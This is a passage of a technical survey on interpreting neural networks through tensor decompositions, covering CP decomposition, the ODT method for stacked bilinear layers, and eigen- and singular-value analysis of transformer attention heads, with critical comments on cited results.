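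A real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with slices S₁ and S₂ has rank three if S₂S₁⁻¹ has complex eigenvalues. In the layer that squares a complex number, S₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and S₂ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The product S₂S₁⁻¹ is a rotation by 90 degrees, with eigenvalues i and −i. This rotation has no real eigenvectors, so the tensor can't be written as a sum of two real rank-one terms.

The digit classifier could meet the conditions for Jennrich's algorithm, but the algorithm would only recover the rows of L and R that we started with. The TinyStories layer has four times as many hidden units as input dimensions, so the algorithm doesn't apply.

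### More terms than dimensions

A decomposition is overcomplete if it has more terms than the tensor has dimensions along each index. Most language-model layers have overcomplete decompositions. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) notes that some assumption about the tensor is unavoidable because the problem is hard in the worst case. The paper assumes that the tensor is generic, meaning that the vectors in its decomposition lie outside a set of measure zero. Its algorithm extends Jennrich's and handles up to 4n/3 terms for n × n × n tensors, or 682 terms when n = 512.

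Algorithms can handle more terms under stronger assumptions. In 2016, Tengyu Ma, Jonathan Shi and David Steurer gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decomposes sums of up to roughly n^1.5 terms a ⊗ a ⊗ a, ignoring logarithmic factors, when every vector a is drawn at random. For n = 512, n^1.5 is about 11,600, well above the 2,048 hidden units of the TinyStories layer.

But a layer's tensor doesn't have this form, because each hidden unit has three different vectors and trained weights aren't random. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost orthogonal, which makes the terms easy to separate. Training can give many hidden units similar vectors, particularly if those units jointly represent one concept.

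These limits are also far below the uniqueness bounds from the previous section. For ranks between the two, the theorems show that almost all tensors have a unique decomposition, but they don't provide a fast way to find it.

### Alternating least squares

People usually fit CP decompositions with alternating least squares. They choose a number of terms R and start with random vectors a, b and c for each term. With all the b and c vectors fixed, the sum Σ_r a_rk b_ri c_rj is linear in the a vectors, so ordinary least squares finds the best a vectors. The algorithm then updates the b vectors in the same way, then the c vectors, and repeats until the error stops falling.

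No update can increase the error, but the procedure may stop at a decomposition that is far from the best, and different random starts can lead to different results. It can also become extremely slow when several terms are nearly parallel. If no best approximation exists, as for the tensor T above with R = 2, the error keeps shrinking while the terms grow and cancel each other, so the resulting decomposition depends on how many cycles are run.

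The algorithm doesn't choose the number of terms, R, either. Tarasov and colleagues note that this choice has to be heuristic because tensor rank is NP-hard to compute. Going from 20 terms to 21 in a CP decomposition can change all the earlier terms, unlike in an SVD, so an interpretation of the first decomposition may not apply to the second.

Constraints can make the fit more stable, and Tarasov and colleagues list non-negativity, orthogonality and sparsity as constraints on the vectors. Non-negativity suits the fluorescence measurements from the previous section, because a chemical can't emit a negative amount of light. It suits weights less well, since the negation circuit depended on both a positive and a negative eigenvector. A penalty on the size of the vectors stops them from growing without limit, but the strength of the penalty affects the answer.

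For a bilinear layer, one could initialize the algorithm with the hidden units instead of at random. With R equal to the hidden width, the error would then start at zero, so the algorithm would leave the hidden units unchanged.

### Fixing the output index

Choosing an output direction largely removes these difficulties, because it reduces the tensor to an interaction matrix. Standard routines find the matrix's eigenvectors in polynomial time, without a random start or a choice of R. A best approximation exists for every number of terms, and we can compute its error from the eigenvalues left out. Flattening the tensor for an SVD has the same advantages. These advantages are probably a large part of why interpretability research has relied on these two methods.

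The drawback is that each output direction gets its own eigenvectors, so two outputs that use the same input feature may represent it with different vectors. A CP decomposition would describe the feature once and give its weight in each output.

For two outputs, matrix methods can sometimes still find shared directions. If we symmetrise the slices S₁ and S₂ from the example and run Jennrich's algorithm on them, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the layer becomes

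- y₁ = ¾ (x₁)² + ¼ (x₁ + 2x₂)²
- y₂ = 2¾ (x₁)² + ¼ (x₁ + 2x₂)².

Both outputs now use the same two squares, with different weights. Two outputs can't always share squares this way, as the layer that squares a complex number shows. With three or more outputs, a single set of directions generally can't diagonalise all the interaction matrices. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* notes that it seems to be unknown whether computing the rank is already NP-hard for tensors with three or four slices. The digit classifier has ten slices, and the TinyStories layer has 512.

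## Three bilinear layers decomposed as one network

Matrix methods work well on a single bilinear layer, but in a deep network the later layers may barely use what an earlier layer computes most strongly. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) decompose a whole stack of bilinear layers, which they call a χ-net, as one tensor. They test the method on a three-layer network that classifies house-number digits.

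### How depth raises the degree

A χ-net consists of a linear embedding, bilinear layers and a linear unembedding. Its layers have no separate output matrix D, because the L and R of the next layer can absorb one.

Suppose the first layer computes z₁ = 10x₁² and z₂ = x₂², and the second computes y = 0.0001z₁² + z₂². In terms of the input, y = 0.01x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. Each layer doubles the degree by multiplying pairs of its inputs, so n layers give a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ. The degree is 8 for three layers and about four billion for 32.

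Without biases, every term would have exactly this degree. Dooms and colleagues expect such a model to generalise badly, because real problems often depend on terms of lower degree. They therefore append a constant 1 to the input, which also allows terms of every lower degree.

The tensor of a whole n-layer stack has one index for the output and one for each of the 2ⁿ input factors. The three-layer classifier has 256 embedding coordinates plus the constant as input and ten digit scores as output, so its tensor would have 10 · 257⁸ entries, about 1.9 × 10²⁰. The tensors of the three separate layers have about 50 million entries in total. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that these separate tensors are already a decomposition of the big one, and that their storage grows only linearly with depth.

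### A tree of copies

A bilinear layer takes the same vector as input twice, once through L and once through R. Dooms and colleagues draw this as a copying step followed by a tensor with two separate inputs. We can then give each input its own copy of the layer below, and repeat this down to the embedding. With three layers, this gives a tree with one copy of layer 3 at the top, two of layer 2, four of layer 1 and eight of the embedding.

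Copying is not linear, since doubling x quadruples x ⊗ x. In the tree, copying happens only at the bottom, where all eight embeddings receive the same image. Everything above is a fixed tensor network, so linear algebra applies to it. Tree-shaped networks of this kind are older than χ-nets. *Expressive power of recurrent neural networks* (2017) describes one, the hierarchical Tucker decomposition, as a binary tree of bilinear units. In a χ-net, all copies of a layer must also have the same weights.

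Normalisation can break this construction. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size, so the output is no longer a polynomial in the input. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by a single average, which they fold into the weights after training.

### Orthogonalising from the bottom up

The algorithm is called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation. It starts with the embedding and works upwards, flattening each layer's symmetrised tensor into a matrix M with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The RQ decomposition factors M into CW, where C is square and the rows of W are orthonormal. W replaces the layer, and C moves into the next layer. That layer takes two copies of its input, so C multiplies both its L and its R.

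In the small example, C is the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. The first layer becomes z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂², and the second becomes y = 0.01z₁² + z₂². The function is the same, but the factor of 10 is now in the layer above. In a full χ-net, whatever remains after the last layer goes into the unembedding.

### A Gram matrix at each connection

ODT then computes a Gram matrix G, which measures how much the layers above a connection use each direction there. For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the squared size of the part of the whole network's tensor that passes through v.

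At the top, G is UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. ODT then works downwards. If G is the Gram matrix at a layer's output and W_kij is its orthogonalised tensor, the Gram matrix at its input is

G′_ij = Σ_klm W_kim G_kl W_ljm.

The layer's other input appears only as the shared index m, because the orthogonalised branch below it contracts with itself to the identity. All copies of a layer have the same Gram matrix, so one calculation per layer is enough.

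In the example, the second layer's interaction matrix is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1, so G′ has entries 0.0001 and 1. z₁ therefore contributes almost nothing to the tensor. An SVD of the original first layer alone would have ranked z₁ first, with a singular value of 10 against 1 for z₂, because it doesn't account for the second layer's small weight on z₁.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues run a similar recursion from the bottom up, without orthogonalising first. Starting with the identity matrix, each layer replaces G with

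½ D [(LGLᵀ) ⊙ (RGRᵀ) + (LGRᵀ) ⊙ (RGLᵀ)] Dᵀ.

(They omit the ½, which cancels in their application.) The trace of the last G is the squared norm of the whole tensor, 1.0001 in the example. Computing it takes only ordinary matrix products, and the same computation can compare two models if each side uses a different model's weights.

### Diagonalising and cutting

ODT finds the eigenvectors of each Gram matrix, keeps those with the largest eigenvalues and removes the other directions from the layers on both sides of the connection. Removing z₁ from the example leaves y = x₂⁴.

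The decomposition takes O(n·h⁴) time for n layers of width h, mainly because each flattened layer has h rows and h² columns. Dooms and colleagues report that the running time is rarely a problem, but that the h³ entries of each layer's tensor take up too much memory in wide models.

Unlike fitting a CP decomposition, ODT needs no random start and has a known bound on its truncation error. The three-layer tree has 15 connections. If every cut removes at most ε²/15 of the tensor's squared norm, the truncated tensor differs from the original by at most a fraction ε of its norm. According to *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014), standard truncation on a balanced tree for d indices has an error at most √(2d − 3) times the best possible, which is √15, or about 3.9, times for the nine indices here. *Linear Systems and Eigenvalue Problems* (2026), a list of open questions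 from a workshop, reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm generally improves on the standard error bound.

The cutting rule in the χ-net paper needs a correction. Dooms and colleagues write it with the squared norms of the Gram matrices and call the eigenvalues of these matrices singular values. The eigenvalues are already squared singular values, as *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) shows for the standard method. The printed rule therefore squares the singular values twice and allows cuts that are too large. In the example, it would allow removing z₁ at ε = 0.001, although the actual error is 0.01. The guarantee holds if the rule uses the eigenvalues without squaring them.

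### Distance between tensors and loss

The bound limits the distance between two tensors, not the change in the model's loss. Removing z₁ changes the tensor in the example by 1%. At the input (1, 1), the output changes from 1.01 to 1, but at (10, 1) it changes from 101 to 1. The tensor norm gives all input directions equal weight, whether or not real images vary along them. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work and are working on including the dataset in the decomposition.

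The distance can also overstate how much two networks differ. For example, one network can compute x₁²x₂² by multiplying x₁² with x₂², and another by squaring x₁x₂. Even after symmetrising each layer, their tensors have no nonzero entry in the same place. Averaging each tensor over all orders of its input indices would make them equal, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that this takes too much computation, because it requires building the full tensor and destroys the tree.

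### The house-number classifier

Dooms and colleagues used greyscale versions of the images in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. SVHN is harder than MNIST, and they report that a linear model classifies only 23% of the images correctly. Their three-layer χ-net reaches about 85%.

ODT removed about 70% of the dimensions at the connections without lowering the accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Part of this reduction would be possible in any classifier with ten classes. The unembedding uses at most ten directions of the last hidden vector, so at least 246 of that vector's 256 dimensions can be removed without changing any score. Those 246 are about a quarter of all dimensions at the four connections of the original stack.

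The loss behaved less simply than the accuracy, and dipped when about 90% of the dimensions had been removed. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the network may have a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail destabilises the model but removing all of it helps.

They also compared ODT with a separate SVD of each layer. The effective dimension is a soft count like the one in the MNIST experiments.

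| Connection | Separate SVDs | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The effective dimension of 2.1 is so low because the appended constant has a very large singular value, not because the model uses only two visual features. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 for all layers, which is still far below the values from separate SVDs. The researchers think this value reflects the dataset. If the ODT column uses the Gram eigenvalues without taking square roots, part of the gap comes from squaring the singular values. For example, singular values of 1 and 0.5 have an effective dimension of 1.8, but their squares have only 1.5. The accuracy after truncation doesn't depend on whether the values are squared.

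Training with input noise and a weight decay of 1.0 probably helped too. In the MNIST experiments, weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues.

### Nearly linear lower layers

The patterns in the embedding include edge detectors and rough digit shapes. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm. Multiplying a feature by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add up features from the layer below. Only the third layer has many interactions between features.

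This lets us extend the eigenvector method to the whole network. Dooms and colleagues find the eigenvectors of each digit's interaction matrix in the third layer, then keep only the linear part of the lower layers. If M₁ and M₂ are the linear parts and E is the embedding, an eigenvector v corresponds to the pixel pattern (M₂M₁E)ᵀv. The top patterns look like typical digits. As on MNIST, the negative patterns often show a stroke that would turn the digit into another, such as a stroke that closes the top of a 5 to make a 9.

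The pictures leave out the lower layers' quadratic terms, which may matter more than the "90%" figure suggests. The squared norms of the parts add up to the squared norm of the whole, so if one part has 90% of the norm, the rest has about 44%. Replacing the first two layers with their linear parts and measuring the accuracy would test this directly, but the paper does not do so.

Explaining an individual decision also required more than the top patterns. For a 3 that looked almost like a 9, the strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9. But many small negative terms lowered the score for 9, and the model narrowly chose 3.

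### Accuracy against ReLU networks

The abstract of the paper claims that χ-nets "retain equal accuracy" compared with their baselines, while an appendix claims "near-accuracy parity". These are the results:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The ReLU network does better than the χ-net at every depth. With three layers, the χ-net makes about 15% more errors, and even a one-layer ReLU network beats it. "Near parity" is a fair, if generous, description of these results, but "equal" is wrong. Dooms and colleagues add that training for more epochs helps ReLU networks but sometimes doesn't help χ-nets, so the gap may not close when data is limited.

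The table also helps explain why the lower layers are nearly linear. A χ-net with a single bilinear layer gets 83.8% on SVHN, and two more layers add only 1.6 points, although the *Deep Interpretable Models* web page by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues describes SVHN as a dataset that single-layer models can't solve. One round of multiplication is enough for most of the task, and the three-layer model seems to do most of that multiplication in its last layer. The experiment shows that ODT can detect when a deep network is effectively shallow, which separate SVDs could not, but it is a weak test of whether ODT can explain a network that needs its depth.

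### What a faithful decomposition should preserve

Three of the four researchers who developed the χ-net later worked on *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026), which proposes a general standard for such explanations. The standard requires an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct every component it covers, within a tolerance. If a model is restructured before it is explained, the only requirement for the restructuring is that the new version as a whole matches the original.

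ODT fits the second requirement. It can remove a layer's strongest output, as it did with z₁, if the whole tensor barely changes. Gauderis and colleagues note that simplifying each component separately misses patterns that span several layers, while matching only the whole tensor makes it harder to tie a claim to a particular part of the original model.

They argue that an accurate account of every component also recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the accounts are exact, but small errors grow quickly in a χ-net. If an explanation makes the embedding 1% too strong, the degree-8 terms become about 8% too strong, because 1.01⁸ ≈ 1.08. The complete network therefore needs a separate check, even when the error in each component is within tolerance.

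Gauderis and colleagues also warn that compression alone doesn't make a model understandable, because the simpler parts may be harder for people to interpret or too numerous to combine. They cite the χ-net results as early evidence that tensor networks could make the search for good decompositions tractable.

### Deeper models

Deep networks without elementwise functions can be trained on harder tasks. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) describes image classifiers with 34 to 56 blocks that unfold into the same kind of tree. With 44 blocks, the unfoldable version reached 77.2% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs. Adding layer normalisation raised this to 79.4%, but the network could then no longer be unfolded. The experiments measured the models' performance and did not test whether their weights can be interpreted.

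The method would still run on a deeper χ-net, and the Gram matrices might again have few large eigenvalues, but the result would be harder to interpret. If all three layers had used quadratic terms heavily, an eigenvector of the last layer would not correspond to a single pixel pattern. Even with 14 features after the embedding, a polynomial of degree 8 can have 319,770 terms. One could still follow the computation one layer at a time, with about 120 coefficients per output, but explaining a prediction would require combining the coefficients from all three layers.

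The error guarantee also weakens with depth, because the number of connections in the tree doubles with each layer. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% means that each cut can remove at most 0.07% of the squared norm in a three-layer network, and about one part in a trillion in a 32-layer network. Actual errors could be much smaller than the bound, but one would have to measure them.

Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may contain complex cross-layer interactions that are harder to interpret. On their project page, CompInterp (2025), they announced they were extending the approach to convolutional networks and transformers. A more informative test than SVHN would be a task on which a one-layer χ-net fails and each further layer clearly improves accuracy.

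## Attention heads as bilinear forms

A χ-net transforms a single vector, but a language model also has to combine information from different tokens, which it does with attention heads. A head's scores are bilinear, but the softmax applied to them is not a polynomial, so researchers either decompose the matrices around the softmax or hold its output fixed.

### Two matrices per head

The framework that Anthropic published in 2021 describes each head with two matrices. The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, scores the current token x against a token y as xᵀW_QK y. The output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head moves. If softmax turns the score for y into the weight w_y, the head adds

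Σ_y w_y W_OV y

to the residual stream at the current token. The two matrices have separate roles: W_QK determines which tokens the head reads from, and W_OV what it copies from them. Once the weights are fixed, each token's contribution depends only on that token. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up.

In a one-layer transformer without MLP layers, we can multiply the embedding and unembedding into a head's QK and OV matrices, which turns each into a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The QK table gives the attention score of every current token against every earlier one. The OV table gives how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Together, they describe what "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls skip-trigrams, in which the current token B attends to an earlier token A,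 making C more likely to come next.

W_OV maps the residual stream to itself, so it has eigenvectors. Some heads have large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token. These heads may delete information, because a head with eigenvalue −1 for a direction v removes v from the stream when it attends only to the current token.

### Only the products matter

For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K. The two changes cancel in W_QᵀW_K, so every score stays the same. An individual query coordinate therefore has no meaning of its own, and the same is true of value coordinates. Hidden units in a bilinear layer differ because the entrywise product fixes their basis.

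GPT-2 Small has token vectors of length 768, and its heads have 64-dimensional queries and keys. Each W_QK therefore has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64. The multiplied matrices are the right objects to analyze, although running a model with them would be very inefficient.

Positional information complicates this. O'Desky compares three common schemes. Older models add a position vector to each token vector, which gives the score extra linear and constant terms. ALiBi leaves the bilinear part unchanged and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Rotary embeddings (RoPE) rotate the query by an angle that depends on the distance, so a head has a different query-key matrix for each distance. RoPE also limits the choice of M, which must commute with the rotation. If each plane of the rotation turns at a different rate, M can only rotate and scale within each plane.

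### Why the order of the two tokens matters

The antisymmetric part, which has no effect in an MLP layer, can distinguish "x attends to y" from "y attends to x" in attention.

Suppose pronouns have the vector (1, 0), names have (0, 1), and W_QK has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The attention score is then 1 when a pronoun attends to a name and 0 when a name attends to a pronoun. The symmetric part of W_QK contributes 0.5 in both cases, while the antisymmetric part adds 0.5 in the first case and subtracts 0.5 in the second. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing when a token attends to itself.

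O'Desky measured the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of W_QK in 9,512 heads from fourteen models, including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Mistral Small. In every head, the symmetric part had exactly n positive and n negative eigenvalues, where n is the dimension of the queries and keys, and the rest were zero. He proved that this holds whenever the rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent when taken together. Almost all weights meet this condition if n is at most half the length of the token vectors.

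This happens for the same reason that a hidden unit has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. With x on both sides, the score is a sum of n products (q_r·x)(k_r·x), where q_r and k_r are rows of W_Q and W_K. Each product is a difference of two squares, so the sum has n positive and n negative squares. If all 2n rows are linearly independent, Sylvester's law of inertia implies that there are also n positive and n negative eigenvalues.

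For n = 1, take q = (1, 0) and k = (0.6, 0.8). W_QK has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and its symmetric part has eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.2. The theorem determines how many eigenvalues have each sign, but not their sizes.

Every head in GPT-2 has 64 negative eigenvalues and 64 positive ones, so the presence of negative eigenvalues alone can't explain why a particular head behaves as it does. Migliarini reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative in one head, and suggested that they caused its "self-suppressing" behaviour, but that count covered only the 64 largest eigenvalues by magnitude.

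### What training adds

Training determines the sizes of the eigenvalues. O'Desky sorted the positive and negative eigenvalues of each head by size and compared the two lists. He counted a head as balanced if the squared differences between the lists totaled at most 2% of the symmetric part's squared norm.

| Model | Positive eigenvalues dominate | Balanced | Negative eigenvalues dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
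| GPT-2 Small | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| OPT-13B | 75.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All fourteen models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

A token tends to score highly against tokens with vectors like its own when positive eigenvalues dominate, and low when negative ones do. O'Desky cautions that his measures don't identify what a head computes.

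He also found that trained heads tend to be more symmetric than random ones. In a head with random weights, the symmetric part has about half of the squared norm. It has a larger share in 76% to 99% of trained heads, depending on the model, so a head that scores x highly against y often also scores y highly against x.

The antisymmetric part is closely related to the symmetric one. In the example with n = 1, its entries are 0.4 and −0.4, and 0.4 is the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2, the sizes of the symmetric part's eigenvalues. This relation always holds for a single pair of rows. In trained heads, the typical sizes of the eigenvalues approximately follow the same relation. The median ratio for each model is between 1.01 and 1.05, and a ratio of 1 would be an exact match. O'Desky doesn't know whether this comes from the architecture, the optimisation or the data.

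The most discouraging result for interpretation is that most heads have a high effective rank. Measured by a soft count of the squared singular values of W_QK, the median effective rank is 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads have one below 2. The soft count used for the digit classifier, which doesn't square the values, would be at least as high. Keeping only a few directions would therefore leave out most of a typical query-key matrix, unlike in the classifier.

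For the two RoPE models, Pythia and Mistral Small, O'Desky analyzed the matrix for distance zero. At that distance, a token is scored against itself, so the antisymmetric part has no effect. His theorem applies at every other distance too, but the sizes he measured may not.

### What softmax blocks

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 2 and 0 for the current token. Softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a third token also scores 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The first token's contribution has nearly halved, although neither its vector nor the current token's vector has changed. The coefficient for each pair of tokens therefore depends on the other tokens, so no fixed tensor describes the head's output exactly.

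A common workaround is to freeze the attention pattern. Researchers run the model on a text, record the softmax weights and treat them as constants. Each head is then a linear map, so they can trace a feature from one token through W_OV into later layers. This leaves W_QK out of the analysis, so they can't explain why a head attended where it did.

### Singular vectors of trained heads

Decomposing W_QK and W_OV separately avoids softmax altogether. An SVD writes the score as

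xᵀW_QK y = Σ_r s_r (u_r·x)(v_r·y),

where s_r is a singular value. Each term pairs a direction in the current token with a direction in the other token. For W_OV, each term reads along one direction and writes along another. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 such terms, leaving biases aside. They don't depend on the choice of M, because the SVD uses only the products.

In 2022, interpretability researchers multiplied the singular vectors of W_OV in GPT-2 Medium by the unembedding matrix and found that many of the resulting lists of highest-scoring tokens had a recognisable theme. But a list of tokens doesn't establish what a direction does in the model. Small changes in the weights can also mix singular vectors whose singular values are close, as with eigenvectors.

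Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested which directions GPT-2 Small needs for particular tasks. They took the SVD of W_QK and W_OV in every head, and of the input and output matrices in every MLP layer. They then gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1 and trained only the masks. The training objective rewarded matching the original model's predictions and penalised large masks. In W_OV and the MLP matrices, they replaced whatever the masks removed with activations from an altered prompt that had a different answer.

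The first task was to complete text such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the correct name, here Jerry. The second was to predict a number larger than another number in the text, and the third was to choose the right pronoun. "Exact match" in the table appears to be how often the masked and original models predict the same token.

| Task | Directions removed | Exact match | Accuracy, masked / original |
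|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Greater number | 95% | 33% | not reported |
| Pronoun | 97% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

The pronoun result is strong. Ahmad and colleagues also claim "minimal impact on performance" for the number task, but an exact-match rate of 33% doesn't support this. The low figure may be partly harmless, because many larger numbers are equally good answers, but the paper would need an accuracy score to show that.

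The trained masks matched the original model much better than masks that kept the directions with the largest singular values or random directions, so the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how much its direction matters for a task. The SVD finds the candidate directions from the weights alone, but choosing among them required task data.

The researchers looked most closely at head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work had identified as important for the indirect-object task. Its first direction responds to the first token of any text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens. The 28th direction responds to names, and more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scores 5.22 and then 2.07. The seventh direction has an average value of 3.52 on names and −4.44 on action words such as "went".

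The seventh direction is better described as a contrast between names and actions. Ahmad and colleagues describe the action words as suppressed, but −4.44 is a strong response. In an output-value matrix, a negative value makes the head write the same vector with its sign reversed, and in a query-key matrix, two negative values multiply to a positive score.

The researchers append a 1 to each token vector to include the biases, as in a bilinear layer. One column of the extended query-key matrix multiplies the attended token's 1, so it adds the same amount to all of the current token's scores. Softmax cancels this amount, but the SVD still includes the column, so the column can change the singular vectors without affecting the model.

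The best causal evidence comes from the pronoun task. Changing the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she" flipped the prediction every time. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established each direction's causal role and that they tested only GPT-2 Small. Their masks also can't select a direction that lies between two singular vectors.

### Stacking heads into a tensor

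Separate SVDs don't show whether several heads use the same directions. To compare the heads in a layer, we can stack their query-key matrices into a third-order tensor T_hij, where h is the head. In GPT-2 Small, with twelve heads per layer, this tensor is 12 × 768 × 768. A Tucker decomposition that leaves the head index alone gives

T_hij = Σ_ab C_hab V_ia W_jb.

The columns of V are directions in the current token that all heads share, and the columns of W are shared directions in the attended token. Each slice of the core C is a small query-key matrix for one head. As in any Tucker decomposition, the individual shared directions are not unique.

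The same decomposition can compress the layer, but only if the heads overlap enough. The query and key matrices of the twelve heads contain 1,179,648 numbers. A Tucker decomposition with 256 shared directions on each side needs exactly as many, so it saves memory only with fewer shared directions.

Another option is to stack the projection matrices, such as W_Q for all heads. Tarasov and colleagues include these stacks among the naturally higher-order tensors in a transformer. Stacking suits compression, which aims only to store the same numbers in less space, but it suits interpretation less well because one index of the tensor runs over query coordinates, which are arbitrary for each head. Suppose two heads have identical W_Q and W_K. Applying M to the second head's queries and (Mᵀ)⁻¹ to its keys can make the two slices of the stacked query tensor look unrelated, although both heads still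 compute the same scores.

Tarasov and colleagues observe that the literature often treats tensor decompositions only as a way to compress models. None of the three interpretability works in their survey applies a Tucker decomposition to the attention heads of a trained model.

### A fourth-order tensor without softmax

If we remove softmax and use the scores directly as weights, a head adds (xᵀW_QK y) W_OV y for each token y. This is linear in x and quadratic in y, and its coefficients form a fourth-order tensor:

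T_kijl = (W_OV)_kl (W_QK)_ij.

For a head the size of GPT-2 Small's, T would have about 348 billion entries, but the two matrices determine all of them. Since y appears twice, only the part of T symmetric in j and l affects the output. Some researchers train transformers with this kind of attention.

Removing softmax also makes it harder to define an individual head. Let two heads have scores s₁ and s₂ and output-value matrices V₁ and V₂. Their combined output stays the same if we replace the scores with s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, and the matrices with (V₁ + V₂)/2 and (V₁ − V₂)/2. With softmax, this generally changes the output, because softmax acts on each head's scores separately. Without softmax, the original heads differ from their replacements in having lower rank, since the sum of two query-key matrices of rank 64 usually has rank 128.

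### A tensor for each input

*TensorLens* (January 2026) extends freezing to an entire ordinary transformer. For a text with m tokens and vectors of length d, it produces an m × d × m × d tensor. Each entry gives how much one coordinate of an input token's vector contributes to one coordinate of an output token's vector.

The method runs the model once and uses values recorded from that run to replace each nonlinear step with a linear one. It holds the softmax weights constant, replaces layer normalisation with division by the recorded standard deviation, and replaces the activation function σ with multiplication by the recorded ratio σ(z)/z for each hidden unit. Every layer is then linear, and composing the layers gives the tensor.

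TensorLens gets the ratio σ(z)/z, the modifier that Sharkey called circular, by running the layer on one text. Its tensor therefore describes the result of the attention and activation steps on that text but does not explain why a head attended to a token or why a hidden unit was active.

A layer that squares a single number shows how this differs from a tensor of weights. The weight tensor has one entry, 1, and contracting it twice with x gives x² for every x. Freezing one of the two factors gives 3 at x = 3 and 4 at x = 4. Each value reproduces the output for its own input, but neither describes the layer. At x = 3.1, the frozen value 3 gives 9.3 instead of 9.61. The derivative at 3 would have predicted 9.6, so the frozen tensor is not even the best linear approximation nearby. (For ReLU, the ratio does equal the derivative.)

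*TensorLens* bounds the error for changed inputs, but the bound doesn't resolve this problem. It follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any linear map that reproduces the output on the original input.

The tensor may still show which tokens mattered in a given run. It has about 9.7 billion entries for 128 tokens in BERT-Base, whose vectors have 768 entries, so the researchers reduce each 768 × 768 block to a single number. They tested the resulting maps by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how much the model's final representation changed. On the image model DeiT-Base, their best variant scored above 0.82, while all eight ways of combining ordinary attention matrices scored below 0.6. On BERT, their best variant scored above 0.158 and the eight combinations scored below 0.09. In models that predict the next token, TensorLens ranked first or second, and the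 researchers call these results less conclusive.

Averaging the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", produced a tensor that could be applied to new words. On most relations, this average matched Pythia-1B's answers more often than an earlier linear method did, though on some relations both methods were close to random guessing. Averaging can therefore capture something that several inputs share. Memory limited the experiments to models with about one billion parameters.

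### Paths through attention and a bilinear MLP

A weight tensor can also describe attention and an MLP layer together. Anthropic's framework expands a one-layer transformer without MLPs into a sum of paths, with one direct path from the embedding to the unembedding and a separate path through each head. The direct path can only predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Sharkey extended this expansion to a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP.

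Let e be the current token's embedding and a the summed output of the heads. The MLP receives e + a and computes D(L(e + a) ⊙ R(e + a)). Multiplying this out gives four kinds of term, each with D in front:

- **Le ⊙ Re** uses only the current token. It has a fixed value for each word in the vocabulary, so it can only adjust which words tend to follow that word.
- **La ⊙ Re** multiplies information that a head has moved, passing through L, with the current token, passing through R.
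- **Le ⊙ Ra** does the same with the roles of L and R exchanged.
- **La ⊙ Ra** multiplies the outputs of two heads, or of one head with itself. It can combine two earlier tokens without using the current token's embedding, although the current token still influences where the heads attend.

With twelve heads, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. Swapping L and R doesn't change the layer, so symmetrising merges the two mixed kinds, and also merges each pair of heads with its reverse. This leaves 1 + 12 + 78 = 91 terms. The complete model also has the direct path and the twelve attention paths that skip the MLP. (Sharkey's printed formula for the whole model leaves out the unembedding matrix in front of the MLP terms.)

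In a mixed term, the same earlier token can have different effects depending on the current one, as with the pairs of speaking verbs and commas that predict a quotation mark in the one-layer TinyStories model. This is not possible in a one-layer model without an MLP, where the current token affects how strongly a head attends to an earlier token but not what the head then contributes.

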